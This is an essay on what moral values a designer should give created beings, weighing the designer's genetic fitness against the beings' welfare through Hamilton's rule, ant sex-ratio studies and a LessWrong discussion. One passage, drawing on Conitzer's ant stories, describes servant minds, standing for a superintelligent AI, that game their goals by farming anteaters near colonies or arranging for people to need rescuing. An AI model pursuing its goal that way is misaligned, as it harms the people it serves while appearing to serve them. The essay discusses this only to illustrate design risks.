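# Choosing the moral values of created beings: the designer's fitness or the created beings' welfare

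## What is the designer being asked to choose?

A designer of new beings would have to choose moral values for people who do not exist yet, deciding what they will care about and how much of their own good they will give up for others. These beings might be transhumans (descendants or products of humanity with bodies or minds altered well beyond the present human range), children whose parents selected or edited the embryo, or artificial persons. Nobody can yet set a person's moral values with any precision, so philosophers work mostly with imagined cases. They draw on evolutionary biology, the ethics of having children, and older arguments about what it takes for a person to govern their own life.

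Phil Goetz gave a short version of the problem in the comments under his post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity (or, What kind of sex is most moral?)* (2009) on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality. He noted that people who weigh the claims of the group against those of the individual take the group's members as given. A designer can't do this, because they decide what the members are like. Goetz thought that a population's genetic diversity largely fixes how selfless its members are, so a designer who chooses the diversity is also choosing how selfless they will be. Humans get their balance between self and others from the way they reproduce, but a designer, he wrote in a follow-up comment, is "free, in a way that a human is not" to choose that balance.

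A reader found this hard to follow and asked why the human designer is suddenly free to choose a new morality for his creation, and why he should care about the moral success of the transhumans. The reader also asked, "Shouldn't he create a transhumanity that maximizes his own fitness?"

Goetz answered that the reader was about as wrong as anyone could be. He explained that his post was about a conflict, because the level of diversity in a population that best serves the designer's goal also has moral consequences, which the designer may never have considered. He took the reader to be assuming that whatever is natural is moral, and granted that the reader's conclusion would follow from that assumption. But the reader had just said the reverse, that what is moral does not reduce to what is natural. So the reader may have meant the third question as a reductio: if morality is only a matter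 of fitness, why wouldn't the designer look after his own fitness? Goetz did not directly answer that question or the question of why the designer should care.

Goetz had commented on the question about freedom elsewhere in the thread. He claimed that one can compute how much an average person will value his own life against other lives from how humans reproduce and how closely related they are to the people they meet. An individual can reason his way to a different valuation, he said, but will then be acting against his own psychology and lowering his own fitness. Another commenter replied that if people can do it, it must be consistent with their psychology. That seems right, and it leaves a more modest contrast between a human being, who can with some effort depart from the dispositions he inherited, and a designer, who decides which dispositions the transhuman will start from.

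### The terms of the question

In biology, fitness means success in leaving copies of one's genes in later generations, and it has little to do with health. A man whose six children all have children is fitter than his childless brother, even if the brother is healthier.

The childless brother may still have succeeded in part, since his nephews and nieces carry some of his genes. Biologists account for this with inclusive fitness, which is an individual's effect on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness, written *r*, is how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two random members of the population. Between full siblings it is ordinarily one half. So if a woman forgoes one child of her own and her help lets her sister raise three more, she loses 1 and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5, and her inclusive fitness goes up.

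Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A mother of nine who spends her adult life in severe pain may have very high fitness and very low welfare. Most people would prefer high welfare to high fitness. One commenter on Goetz's post remarked that people have values that promote genetic fitness, but that most people do not value fitness itself. Another said they had chosen to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, so at least one person professes the aim described in the third question.

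Moral values are the settled concerns that decide how an agent weighs its own good against the good of others. A father who would go hungry to feed his son, but not to feed the boy next door, has moral values that put his son first, himself second and the neighbour's boy third. "Moral" is a neutral term here, so even a perfectly selfish person has moral values, and a designer could install those values too.

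Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone values. A realist might hold that torturing a prisoner for fun would be wrong even if every person alive approved of it. Goetz thought a lot depended on whether someone accepts this view. Anyone who doesn't, he wrote, has to set the population's diversity at whatever level best serves the goal, and accept whatever mix of selfishness and selflessness results.

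This reasoning is too hasty. One of his commenters pointed out that a designer's ethics determine the designer's goals, so it is unclear how the two could conflict. A designer who believes there are no moral truths can still want the transhumans to have good lives as much as he wants anything else, which makes their welfare part of his goal. Nor would moral realism necessarily lead a designer to put their welfare first, since a realist could believe that the true morality requires each person to look after himself. Realism does matter when a designer doesn't care what happens to the transhumans, because he may be making a mistake if it is true. If it is false, other people can still dislike his choice and try to stop him, but there is no moral fact, independent of what anybody values, that he has got wrong.

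### Five aims and one transhuman

The reader's last two questions set the designer's fitness against the transhumans' moral success, as though these were the only candidates. At least five different aims are in play in the thread:

1. The designer's own fitness.
2. The designer's wider interests, meaning whatever else he or she wants: comfort, company, a piece of work finished, the safety of particular people.
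3. The created beings' own fitness, that is, the spread of their genes, wherever those genes came from.
4. The created beings' welfare.
5. The good of everyone affected, which takes in the designer, the created beings and any bystanders.

Goetz wrote about the designer's goal without saying what it was, which puts him at the second aim, but his reader substituted the first. When Goetz said in another comment that a moral system must be evolutionarily stable, he was worrying about whether its followers would last, which is close to the third. Moral success could mean several things, and it is not obviously the same as any of the five aims. For example, a transhuman who dies at thirty for a good cause may have succeeded as a moral agent but fared poorly in terms of welfare.

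A designer's aim matters because different aims can lead to different designs, as one case shows. Suppose a designer is deciding how readily a transhuman will sacrifice itself for others. One commenter complained that Goetz had asked where to set the balance without giving a scale to measure it on. We can use lives as the scale, so that the designer chooses who must be in danger, and how many of them, before the transhuman gives up its own life.

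The designer has a daughter and an adopted son. She loves them equally and cares very little about anybody else. The transhuman will carry none of her genes, but it will enjoy its life and have three children of its own. It could face four emergencies, in each of which it can save the people in danger only by dying. The people in danger are the designer's daughter in the first, her adopted son in the second, the transhuman's three children in the third, and two strangers in the fourth. For simplicity, we assume that everyone involved has about the same amount of good life ahead and can expect the same number of further offspring, and we ignore any later rescues the transhuman could make if it survived. In each case, should the designer make the transhuman a being that would die for the people in danger?

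| The designer's aim | Her daughter | Her adopted son | The transhuman's three children | Two strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own fitness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Her wider interests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The transhuman's fitness | No | No | Yes | No |
| The transhuman's welfare | No | No | Probably not | No |
| The good of everyone | Toss-up | Toss-up | Yes | Yes |

No two rows of the table are the same. The designer's fitness and her wider interests differ only over the adopted son, who carries no more of her genes than a stranger does but whom she would be desperate to save. If the aim is the transhuman's fitness, the arithmetic is the same as for the two sisters. Three children at *r* = ½ are worth 1.5 of the transhuman itself, so it should die for them. Two children would be a tie, and if only one were in danger, a designer with this aim would have the transhuman let the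 child die.

The "probably not" in the fourth row is hard to settle. The transhuman would lose a good life by dying, but a parent who has let three children die may not have a good life left to lose. The designer could avoid this problem by making a transhuman who would not grieve, but she would then have to ask whether a life without that sort of attachment is good for the transhuman. People who disagree about what welfare is will disagree about this too.

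The bottom row depends on counting every life equally and adding them up. Many people think that morality permits a person to keep his own life even when two strangers will die, and that giving it up is admirable but optional. That view is about what an existing person may do. It is less help to the designer, who has to give the transhuman some disposition. Even if the designer leaves the choice to the transhuman, he must first decide how it will be disposed to choose.

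Goetz had a whole population in mind, and designing for a population changes the fourth row in particular. If transhumans live together, they might have accidents in which three of them are trapped and a fourth can free them by dying. Each accident kills three if none of them is willing to do this, but only one if all of them are. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one outside, willingness cuts each one's chance of dying from three in four to one in four. So a designer who cared only about her transhumans' welfare would make them willing to sacrifice themselves if they were going to live in a community of transhumans, but not if one was going to live alone among humans. She can't decide how selfless they should be without knowing whom they would be selfless towards and whom they would live among.

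The second aim is also hard to define, because it can include any of the others. If the designer grows fond of the transhuman, its welfare becomes one of her wider interests, and the second row starts to look like the fourth. If she is a philanthropist, it may look like the fifth. The distinction still matters, because a transhuman whose good treatment depends on its designer's affection could lose that treatment if her affection fades.

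### Why the question hardly arises for parents

Parents have always produced people with moral values, and hardly anyone tells them they ought to maximise their own fitness. One reason is that they have so little control. A mother who wants a generous son passes on a random half of her genes, and the father does the same. After that she can praise her son for sharing, set a good example and choose his school, but his friends push him the other way, and at fifteen he may decide that she is a hypocrite and do the opposite.

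Upbringing has some effect on a person's values. One of Goetz's commenters asked how his theory accounted for the differences between individualist and collectivist cultures, and suggested that if humans can vary that much, biology must constrain them only loosely. Goetz replied that these were finer-grained variations that his theory did not try to explain, since all humans reproduce in the same way. But even if the commenter is right, parents only influence their children's values, and no known method of child-rearing reliably produces a son who would gladly die for his mother's convenience.

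The other reason is that, for parents, the five aims mostly coincide. A child carries half of its mother's genes, so its reproductive success is largely hers as well. She usually loves the child, so she already wants it to fare well. The aims do sometimes diverge. A daughter who becomes a nun, for example, may be happy and do a great deal of good but will provide no grandchildren. For most families that is a disappointment at worst. But if a transhuman carries none of the designer's genes, and the designer has no particular reason to love it, there is nothing to make the aims coincide.

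Some parents may end up nearer to the designer's position. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) gives an admittedly crude sketch of transhumanists as people who think parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their children. Choosing among embryos limits a couple to what chance has supplied, while editing an embryo lets them add genes that neither of them carries. If any of the available traits affected how readily a child shares, or how much it minds being used, the parents would be choosing part of its moral values. How large a part would depend on how much genes control these traits, and the child would still grow up among other people with their own opinions about how it should behave.

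## Which moral values would serve the designer's own fitness?

A designer whose only aim is to spread her own genes could work out most of her transhumans' moral values by arithmetic. The place to start is Hamilton's rule, which comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton's work in 1964 on why animals help one another at a cost to themselves. If X can help Y, a gene that disposes X to help will spread when

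*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring X loses by helping, *B* is the number of extra offspring Y has as a result, and *r* is X's relatedness to Y. X's lost offspring count in full because X carries all of its own genes, while Y's extra offspring count only in proportion to *r*.

The designer isn't X, so she has to discount both sides. X's sacrifice for Y raises her inclusive fitness when

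(designer's relatedness to Y) × *B* > (designer's relatedness to X) × *C*

Suppose Y is the designer's child, and X can give up two children of its own so that Y has three more. Then *C* is 2 and *B* is 3, and the result depends on who X is.

| X is | Change in the designer's inclusive fitness | Change in X's inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Another child of hers, Y's full sibling | ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = +0.5 | ½ × 3 − 2 = −0.5 |
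| An unrelated transhuman | ½ × 3 − 0 × 2 = +1.5 | 0 × 3 − 2 = −2 |
| The designer's clone | ½ × 3 − 1 × 2 = −0.5 | ½ × 3 − 2 = −0.5 |

The clone is related to everybody just as the designer is, so its interests match hers exactly. She would gain nothing by making it more selfless than her own fitness requires her to be. An unrelated transhuman's losses do not reduce her fitness, however, so it could give up twenty children instead of two to help her child and her fitness would still rise by 1.5. She would want it to help the child whenever the help did any good.

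### Parents, children and ants

The first row of the table describes ordinary families. A mother gains when one of her children helps a full sibling as long as *B* is greater than *C*, but the helping child gains only if *B* is more than twice *C*. When *B* is between *C* and 2*C*, helping benefits the mother at the child's expense. Robert Trivers worked this out in 1974, and biologists call it parent-offspring conflict.

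Richard Alexander argued in the same year that parents should win, and that offspring should naturally act in their parents' best interests. A mother can so turn some of her children into helpers for the rest, which biologists call parental manipulation. One argument for this is that a selfish child will tend to have selfish children, whose selfishness will then harm it as a parent. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, replied that a gene for selfishness in the young can spread even if it eventually leaves both parent and offspring with fewer descendants. They thought Alexander's point implies only that one should choose a mate who was selfless when young.

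Alexander also saw family squabbles as an efficient way for parents and offspring to tell each other what the parents should do. Trivers and Hare asked what was efficient about kicking, biting and screaming, and why such a system wouldn't be open to deceit. They added that if parents and offspring were only making different estimates of the same quantity, it would be odd for each side's estimate to err in its own favour.

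These replies seem good to me as biology, but they give a designer little to worry about.

 A natural parent has to push against dispositions that the child has already inherited, whereas the designer chooses the dispositions.

The theory's main weakness was that it showed where parents and children disagree but not who gets their way. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, described widespread dissatisfaction with how few testable predictions the theory had produced, and was more hopeful about newer models of how the conflicts end.

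Ants offer an unusually good test because their disagreement is about something we can weigh. A male ant develops from an unfertilised egg and has a single set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are identical. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half the genes they got from their mother, which makes their relatedness ¾. A worker's relatedness to her brother is only ¼. The queen's relatedness to both her sons and her daughters is ½.

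Workers raise the queen's brood, including the males and young queens that will fly off to breed. The queen's genes spread best when the colony gives equal amounts of food to each sex, while a worker's genes spread best when young queens get three times as much as males. At that ratio, males are so scarce that a gram of male leaves three times as many offspring as a gram of queen, which cancels out the worker's closer relatedness to her sisters. These figures assume that each colony has one queen who has mated once, that mating is random and that workers lay no eggs.

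Trivers and Hare predicted that the workers would prevail, since they do the feeding. They gathered counts of winged males and young queens from the nests of 21 ant species with one queen per colony. To estimate the resources needed to raise each sex, they weighed dried museum specimens, usually five of each sex. All 21 species invested more in females. The ratios of female to male investment ranged from 1.57 to 8.88, with a geometric mean of 3.45.

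Dry weight is a rough guide to cost, and it probably exaggerates what females cost. For the one species with good measurements of energy use, switching from weight to calories brought the ratio down from 2.98 to 2.25. Some of the nest samples were also small. But Trivers and Hare had comparisons that make the result harder to dismiss. Solitary bees and wasps have the same sex-determination system but no workers, and in natural nests they spent almost equally on the two sexes, at 1.07 to 1. (Artificial nests gave more female-biased figures, up to about 2 to 1 by weight.)

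Slave-making ants steal young workers from other species. The stolen workers grow up in the raiders' nest and rear the raiders' brood as if it were their mother's. Since they are unrelated to that brood, they have no genetic stake in its sex ratio, so Trivers and Hare expected the queen to get the equal split that suits her. The two slave-making species with usable data had a mean ratio of 1.00, whereas workers of one of the enslaved species produce a ratio of about 3 to 1 in their own nests.

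Two species is a small sample, and a similar prediction failed for a parasitic bumblebee that relies on its host's workers. If its queen was in control, it should also have spent equally on males and females, but it spent about twice as much on females. Trivers and Hare warned that its figure was hard to compare with those for other bumblebees, because they had weighed its females before hibernation and most of the others after.

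In *Natural selection drives the evolution of ant life cycles*, Wilson and Nowak gave a rival explanation of the female bias. Young queens in these species are much heavier than males because they need fat reserves to start a colony alone. Wilson and Nowak argued that if most ants mate only once, a colony should produce equal numbers of each sex so that no male goes to waste, which means putting more resources into the heavier females. On this account, the same sex ratio serves both the queen and her workers.

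Bourke (2015), in *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory*, pointed out a mistake in this reasoning. Suppose a daughter takes twice as many resources to raise as a son. If the population had equal numbers of each, a son would mate as often as a daughter but take half the resources, so mothers who made more sons would have more grandchildren. This would continue until there were two males for every female. Half the males would then never mate, but each mother would still be having as many grandchildren as she could.

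Bourke also had evidence that Wilson and Nowak's account can't easily explain. In some species, certain queens mate more than once, so their workers are less closely related to their sisters, and those colonies raise relatively more males. Experiments that changed the workers' relatedness shifted the sex ratio in the predicted direction. In some ants, workers destroy the queen's male brood, which reduces the colony's output. Bourke granted that some species don't fit and that the sex ratio is often a compromise between queen and workers, but the evidence that the two are in conflict still looks strong.

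Trivers and Hare also thought this sex-determination system had made worker castes more likely to evolve, but the University of Oxford's *How insects’ sex is determined is unlikely to be what makes them so social* reports that this is probably wrong. The sex-ratio evidence doesn't depend on that claim.

### What an unrelated transhuman would care about

An unrelated transhuman would be in much the same position as the stolen ants, with no genetic stake in the designer's family. To serve her fitness, it should value people by how closely they are related to her and how much they can still contribute to future generations. It should value her daughter highly, and a niece of the same age half as much.

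Oddly, if the designer is seventy, can't have more children and no longer helps anyone raise theirs, a transhuman whose values serve her fitness should let her drown to save a twenty-year-old second cousin she has never met.

Strangers' welfare would not matter in itself. The transhuman should steal from them if the proceeds would help the daughter raise another child, unless getting caught would harm the family more than the proceeds would help it. It would keep its promises to the neighbours as long as the family needed their goodwill.

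The transhuman should take some care of its own life, because a dead transhuman can't help anyone. Suppose it could either die now so that the daughter has three more children, or survive and help her have four more over the years. Dying would add 1.5 to the designer's fitness and surviving would add 2, so it should stay alive. If the designer could easily build a replacement that did the same work, it should die. Its children would matter only if they would be useful too, and its happiness only if happy transhumans worked better. Whether it would be wrong to create such a being is a separate question.

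The designer has to decide what would motivate the transhuman, as well as what it should do. Biologists can usually ignore motives, since they define altruism by its effects on reproduction. According to AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 4*, some would rather not call sterile workers altruistic at all, because the genes behind their selfless behaviour are spreading at the expense of others. A commenter on *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity* similarly wrote that an aphid is "just being an aphid," not acting morally, when it bursts to plug a hole in its colony's shelter with glue.

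A transhuman would need its own reasons to serve the designer's fitness. The designer could give it attachments that usually lead it to do so, such as a love of her grandchildren. Evolution did something similar with humans, but other commenters in the thread noted that organisms act on inherited dispositions, which can stop promoting fitness when the environment changes quickly. For example, sexual desire reliably led to children until people had contraception.

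In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer shows how badly such attachments could go wrong. Conitzer imagines humans who somehow serve ants, doing what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI and the ants for us, but the stories apply to any designer whose creations understand much more than the designer does. Conitzer sets aside whether the servants' own good matters, as a designer who cared only about her fitness would.

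In the first story, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. Then a disease kills many of the ants, and the humans don't know what to do because they never studied anything beyond their tasks. In the second, the humans are free and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to hunt, and some of the ants get eaten. Similarly, a transhuman who loved rescuing the designer's grandchildren might make sure they often needed rescuing.

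Restricting the servants also limits how much they can help. In another story, the humans may take only actions that the ants can recognise, such as steering an infected ant away from the nest. The humans know that a fungus is killing the colonies, but they are not allowed to make an antifungal.

The designer could instead give the transhuman the explicit aim of maximising her fitness and let it work out how. Her exact definition of fitness would then matter. It might, for example, count a warehouse full of her cells, growing in vats, as copies of her genes in later generations. Even if it didn't, the transhuman might press the designer's daughter to have twelve children she doesn't want. The transhuman would be doing what it was designed to do, so a designer who objected must care about something besides fitness.

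Conitzer's stories depend on an enormous gap in understanding. Conitzer allows that people could, with effort and help, still contribute usefully to the decisions of an AI that was only somewhat cleverer than they are. A designer whose transhumans were only a little cleverer than she is would probably notice the equivalent of an anteater farm and could stop it.

### Does genetic diversity settle the matter?

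Goetz tied selflessness to diversity because he thought the members of a less diverse population, who share more of their genes, will do more for one another. His rule of thumb was that someone who shares half their genes with the members of a group will be indifferent between saving their own life and saving the lives of two members. He gave ants, honeybees and slime moulds as examples of close relatives that cooperate to a degree that humans would find horrific.

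Diversity also affects how a population solves problems. A varied population tries many new approaches, which Goetz called exploration, while a uniform one mostly reuses what has already worked, which he called exploitation. For any goal and environment, some mixture of the two gives the fastest progress, and Goetz worried about a designer who sets the level of diversity only to maximize that progress.

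The trouble starts with the rule of thumb, which treats relatedness as the raw share of genes that two individuals have in common. Hamilton's rule needs relatedness measured against the population average. One way to write it is

*r* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

where *p* is the chance that a gene from one individual matches the corresponding gene from the other, and *a* is the chance of a match between two random members of the population. If random pairs match half the time, full siblings match three-quarters of the time, and *r* is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = ½. Now make the population much more uniform, so that random pairs match 99% of the time. Full siblings match 99.5% of the time, and *r* is (0.995 − 0.99) / 0.01, which is ½ again. Two random strangers have an *r* of 0 in both populations. The raw share would also make humans far more selfless than they are, since any two people have more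 than 99% of their DNA in common.

Even nearly identical beings would have no evolutionary reason to help each other. Suppose everyone in a uniform population helps everyone else, and a mutant appears that accepts help but gives none. It benefits without giving up anything to help others, so its descendants multiply. A commenter made much the same point to Goetz, that selfish mutants can invade a population of only "good citizens". So uniformity alone doesn't meet Goetz's own demand for evolutionary stability.

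Ants and aphids are a different case because their colonies differ genetically from one another. A worker's nestmates share more of her genes than the average ant does, so helping them favors her genes over competing ones. A designer who wanted natural selection to keep her transhumans selfless would therefore need many distinct families, each genetically uniform.

Stuart West and colleagues concluded in a 2002 review that competition between relatives can reduce or remove the advantage of helping them. In a simple model Peter Taylor published in 1992, offspring tend to settle near where they were born. Their neighbours therefore tend to be relatives, which makes helping them more worthwhile, but these relatives also compete for the same places to breed, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly. If an island has room for ten adults and X helps her sister raise three extra young, three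 others will have to go without a place, and they are probably X's relatives too.

A designer could avoid most of these difficulties by setting selflessness directly. One of Goetz's commenters imagined an intelligent queen who gives each type of sterile worker whatever genes are useful for its job. The workers differ a good deal but still cooperate, because their genes can last only if they help the queen reproduce. Someone replying in the thread granted that the assumptions of evolutionary theory no longer hold when someone can control individual genes.

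The link between diversity and exploration is also weak. The same critic argued that identical clones could explore perfectly well by running different experiments, and that human progress now depends much more on differences in ideas than in genes. Goetz answered that he was assuming self-interested agents with their own identities, which he thought covered enough possible worlds to be worth considering, but such agents can run different experiments too.

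Having different kinds of mind may still bring some advantage, since clones could all overlook the same thing. The designer can allow for this by making some transhumans more curious, or better at geometry, while making all of them equally selfless. The designer can choose how much minds vary in each trait separately, whereas Goetz treated variation as a single setting.

Natural selection becomes a problem for her again if the transhumans breed without supervision. Suppose they reproduce by copying themselves, and each is so busy with the designer's family that it leaves only one offspring. A mutant that keeps more time for itself leaves two, as do all its descendants. After ten generations the mutant's line has 1,024 members, while each of the other lines still has one. To keep the values she chose, the designer would have to prevent this. The simplest way would be to make her transhumans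 sterile, like the queen's workers, and build each new one from the original design.

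## Is fitness a good reason for choosing moral values?

A transhuman that served its designer's fitness would steal for the designer's family and let strangers drown. The designer might accept this if fitness were important enough to justify it. The comments on *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity (or, What kind of sex is most moral?)* contain three arguments for taking fitness seriously. One commenter thought a person's own fitness was a reasonable aim simply because it was their own. Goetz argued that anyone who rejects moral realism has to choose whatever values best serve the goal. He also argued that a moral system must be able to survive natural selection.

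### "Because it is mine"

The commenter who professed to maximise inclusive genetic fitness wrote that people can choose their own values, and that this one seemed reasonable "because it is mine". The comment linked to Tim Tyler's essay *Nietzscheanism*, which makes a fuller case. The essay is named after a species in the television series *Andromeda*, genetically engineered supermen whose main purpose is to spread their genes. Tyler recommends that we consciously adopt the same purpose. Other animals follow inherited inclinations that usually spread their genes, but a person who knows that the inclinations serve this purpose can notice when they no longer do. Tyler adds that genes are the only part of a person that could last forever.

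Few people want this, and biology can explain why. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection produced because it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce. Animals act on their adaptations whether or not doing so still helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so our ancestors could hardly have aimed at it. But those who enjoyed fat and sugar left more descendants. When humans became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already liked. Selection for fitness alone therefore left people with "a thousand shards of desire", including love for their children, curiosity and pride in their standing.

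We can check this against what people do. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Most men don't want to do this. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* proposes harder tests. Would you agree to die now and be replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible? If your children moved their minds into silicon and left their genomes behind, would you think they had lost almost all their value? Most parents would still love their children after such a change.

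It is hard to believe that a biologist who uses condoms is pursuing fitness but has poor information about how to get it, as a defender might say of people in general. Goetz had a better reply, that adaptation-execution matters only once evolution has operated in a particular historical setting. A designer could skip that history. Yudkowsky agrees that a being that wanted only inclusive fitness is possible in principle, and imagines grandmothers who babysit until they become a net drain on the family and then kill themselves. So the distinction does not stop a designer from building a transhuman that wants fitness, though it undermines the assumption that the designer herself must want it.

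If she passes all these tests and really does want gene copies, she isn't contradicting herself, any more than someone who wants the world's largest stamp collection is. Yudkowsky objects that such a life would be dull, but he admits that he is judging by human tastes, which came from the same evolutionary process, so someone with different tastes can ignore his objection.

It is less clear what the designer would gain. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in saying that Darwinian fitness is not a property of an individual, and is not the number of offspring an individual happens to have. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, her design was no worse than her sister's. The designer can answer that by fitness she means the actual number of copies of her genes. But strangers already carry nearly all of her gene variants,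 and would go on carrying them if her whole family died. Only the combination is unique to her, and sexual reproduction breaks it up. Each child gets half of her genome, each grandchild about a quarter, and a descendant ten generations on about a thousandth, so the combination won't last unless she and her successors keep cloning her.

"Because it is mine" also doesn't explain why fitness is worth promoting. It gives the designer a reason to promote her own fitness rather than her neighbour's, once she has decided to promote somebody's. But belonging to her isn't enough to make something worth promoting, since her appendix belongs to her too. The transhuman could also use the same words about its own fitness. A consistent egoist can accept this, since he may think that everyone has a reason to serve their own interests. But then the designer's reason doesn't give the transhuman a reason to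 serve her, so she would have to build one into it.

The usual grounds for letting parents favour their own children do not extend to favouring their genes, although the resemblance makes the argument tempting. Few of us would condemn a mother who spends her savings on her son's operation when the money could have saved several strangers. The usual grounds for her partiality are that she loves him, has brought him up and has let him depend on her. These would all apply to an adopted son, but hardly to a child that strangers had with an egg she donated, who carries as many of her genes as her own son does.

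Ordinary partiality also has limits. The mother may spend her own savings on the operation, but she may not take her neighbour's. A transhuman designed purely for her fitness would take the neighbour's money whenever it safely could.

Even a designer who wants to spread her genes may do better if nobody consciously pursues that aim. Tyler quotes Hamilton's suggestion that selfish people succeed best when they sincerely like others, because others can detect pretence. A man who plans to father many children and neglect them can hardly tell the women he courts about his plan. Tyler grants that this is an interesting argument for avoiding his creed today, at least for people who can't lie convincingly. He expects the argument to fail eventually, because governments will be able to read their citizens' minds. Until then, the designer would have some reason to make her transhuman sincerely fond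 of her family and never mention her genes.

### If there are no moral truths

In Goetz's view, a designer who rejects moral realism has nothing to weigh against reaching her goal quickly. She can define the right balance between self and group as whatever balance results. Goetz was not enthusiastic about this, and he ended his post by asking readers whether they were comfortable with it.

But her goal can include the transhumans' welfare. Suppose she wants them to find a cure for a disease. Transhumans of one design would find it in ten years but be miserable. Those of another design would take eleven years but enjoy their lives. If she also wants the transhumans to be happy, she may well accept the extra year, whatever she thinks about moral truth.

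If she cares only about the cure, she will choose the miserable design. That choice follows from her having a single goal, since a moral realist who cared only about the cure, and ignored the moral truths he believed in, would make the same choice. Goetz partly had in mind a strictly goal-oriented AI that adjusts its own components. Such a machine may have no goal besides its task, so it is easier to overlook that the choice comes from having a single goal than it would be with a human designer.

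Nietzsche shows that an anti-realist can have demanding ideals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he was an anti-realist about value but still had a positive vision, in which what matters is the flourishing of the highest human beings. A designer of transhumans who shared that vision would care a good deal about what they were like but, despite the name of Tyler's creed, would have no obvious interest in how many copies of his genes they made.

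An anti-realist designer can also be wrong about what her own values imply. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes a man called Bob, who may misjudge questions about fetuses because he believes they are aware of the outside world. If Bob learned otherwise, he might change his judgement without changing his basic values. Similarly, a designer might ignore her transhumans' welfare because she thinks they can't suffer. If they can, she has made a mistake by her own standards, even if moral realism is false.

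### Natural and good

Some of Goetz's readers accused him of the naturalistic fallacy. In the dispute that followed, people confused G. E. Moore's objection to certain definitions of "good" with the fallacy of appealing to nature.

Moore argued in 1903 that nobody can define "good" in natural terms, such as "pleasant" or "fitness-increasing", and he called the attempt the naturalistic fallacy. If "good" meant "fitness-increasing", there would be no point in asking whether a fitness-increasing disposition is good, but there is. This proves less than Moore hoped, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. For example, "water" and "H₂O" refer to the same substance, though people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O.

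An appeal to nature is an inference that something is good because it is natural. Moore objected to something else, which was defining "good". Someone who defines it as "whatever reduces suffering" does this without appealing to nature, since much of what happens in nature increases suffering. It is also possible to appeal to nature without defining "good", by holding that goodness is indefinable and that everything natural happens to have it.

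Goetz replied to his critics that nobody can define the naturalistic fallacy without presuming moral realism. But the philosopher A. J. Ayer agreed with Moore that "good" has no natural definition, and concluded that moral statements express feelings and don't report facts. An anti-realist can also reject appeals to nature, simply by saying that she doesn't value things for being natural.

Goetz did come close to an appeal to nature. He was dubious of any moral claim that requires people to act against their natures in a way that lowers their fitness, and he gave vegetarianism and celibacy as examples. He said that anyone who concludes that lions are evil for eating zebras has gone wrong, and he didn't accept that the rules are different for humans because humans can reflect on them. But the ability to reflect surely matters here, because it lets a person decide that eating meat is wrong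 and stop, while a lion can't consider the question.

In a better version, another commenter suggested that a moral claim that lowers people's fitness needs a compelling reason behind it, because a loss of fitness is a warning that they may be losing something they value. Celibacy, for example, deprives most people of sex, companionship and children. In this version, the losses matter because people mind them. A designer could make transhumans who didn't mind them, and a loss of fitness would then no longer be a warning.

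Without some such link to what people value, fitness is a poor guide. *The intelligent homosexual's guide to natural selection and evolution* (2011) repeats a 1981 estimate that gay men have about 80 per cent fewer children than straight men, and warns against inferring what is right from what is "selectively beneficial". If the estimate is correct, it is a puzzle for biologists, but it is not evidence that gay men are doing anything wrong. Bostrom makes the point with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

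One of Goetz's commenters defended nature as a reasonable source of moral guidance, because it is friendlier to cooperation than its reputation suggests and because it produced us. Another replied that evolution also produced AIDS, cannibalism and parasitic wasps. That commenter added that evolution produced eyes without being able to see, so producing morality doesn't make evolution moral. A designer who wanted to copy nature's cooperation but not its parasitism would already need some way of telling which is better.

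### Values that would not last

Goetz claims that a moral system must be evolutionarily stable. One commenter argued that it can't be moral to propose a system when you know that cheats will exploit it until it collapses and only they are left. This is a much better argument for stability than those that depend on admiring nature or wanting gene copies, because it should concern even a designer who cares only about her transhumans' welfare.

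Even a small disadvantage is enough to cause trouble. Suppose 99% of the transhumans have the values the designer chose. The other 1% are a rival type that keeps slightly more for itself and leaves 1% more offspring in each generation, and all the offspring take after their parents. After *n* generations,

rivals ÷ originals = (1/99) × 1.01ⁿ

The rivals make up half the population when 1.01ⁿ reaches 99, which takes about 462 generations.

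| Generations | Rivals' share | If a generation takes 25 years | If a generation takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Start | Start |
| 100 | 2.7% | 2,500 years | About 3 months |
| 462 | 50% | 11,550 years | About 15 months |
| 700 | 91% | 17,500 years | About 23 months |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 25,000 years | About 2 years 9 months |

The last column is for uploads, which are minds copied from scanned brains onto computers. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

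Differences in human fertility can be far larger than 1%. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average. The Hutterites believed large families were a sign of God's blessing. Natural selection can favour a belief like that as readily as a direct desire to spread one's genes.

How much the table should worry a designer depends on how far ahead she looks. If generations were as long as human ones, the values she chose would keep their majority for more than eleven thousand years, about twice as long as people have been able to write. Few of us would refuse to found a good society because a worse one would replace it after that. The choice would be harder if the alternative were a mediocre society that lasted forever, at least for someone who judges by results. Another commenter objected that the argument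 has force only for people who judge that way. Someone else suggested that a species that can't survive while acting morally should perhaps accept extinction.

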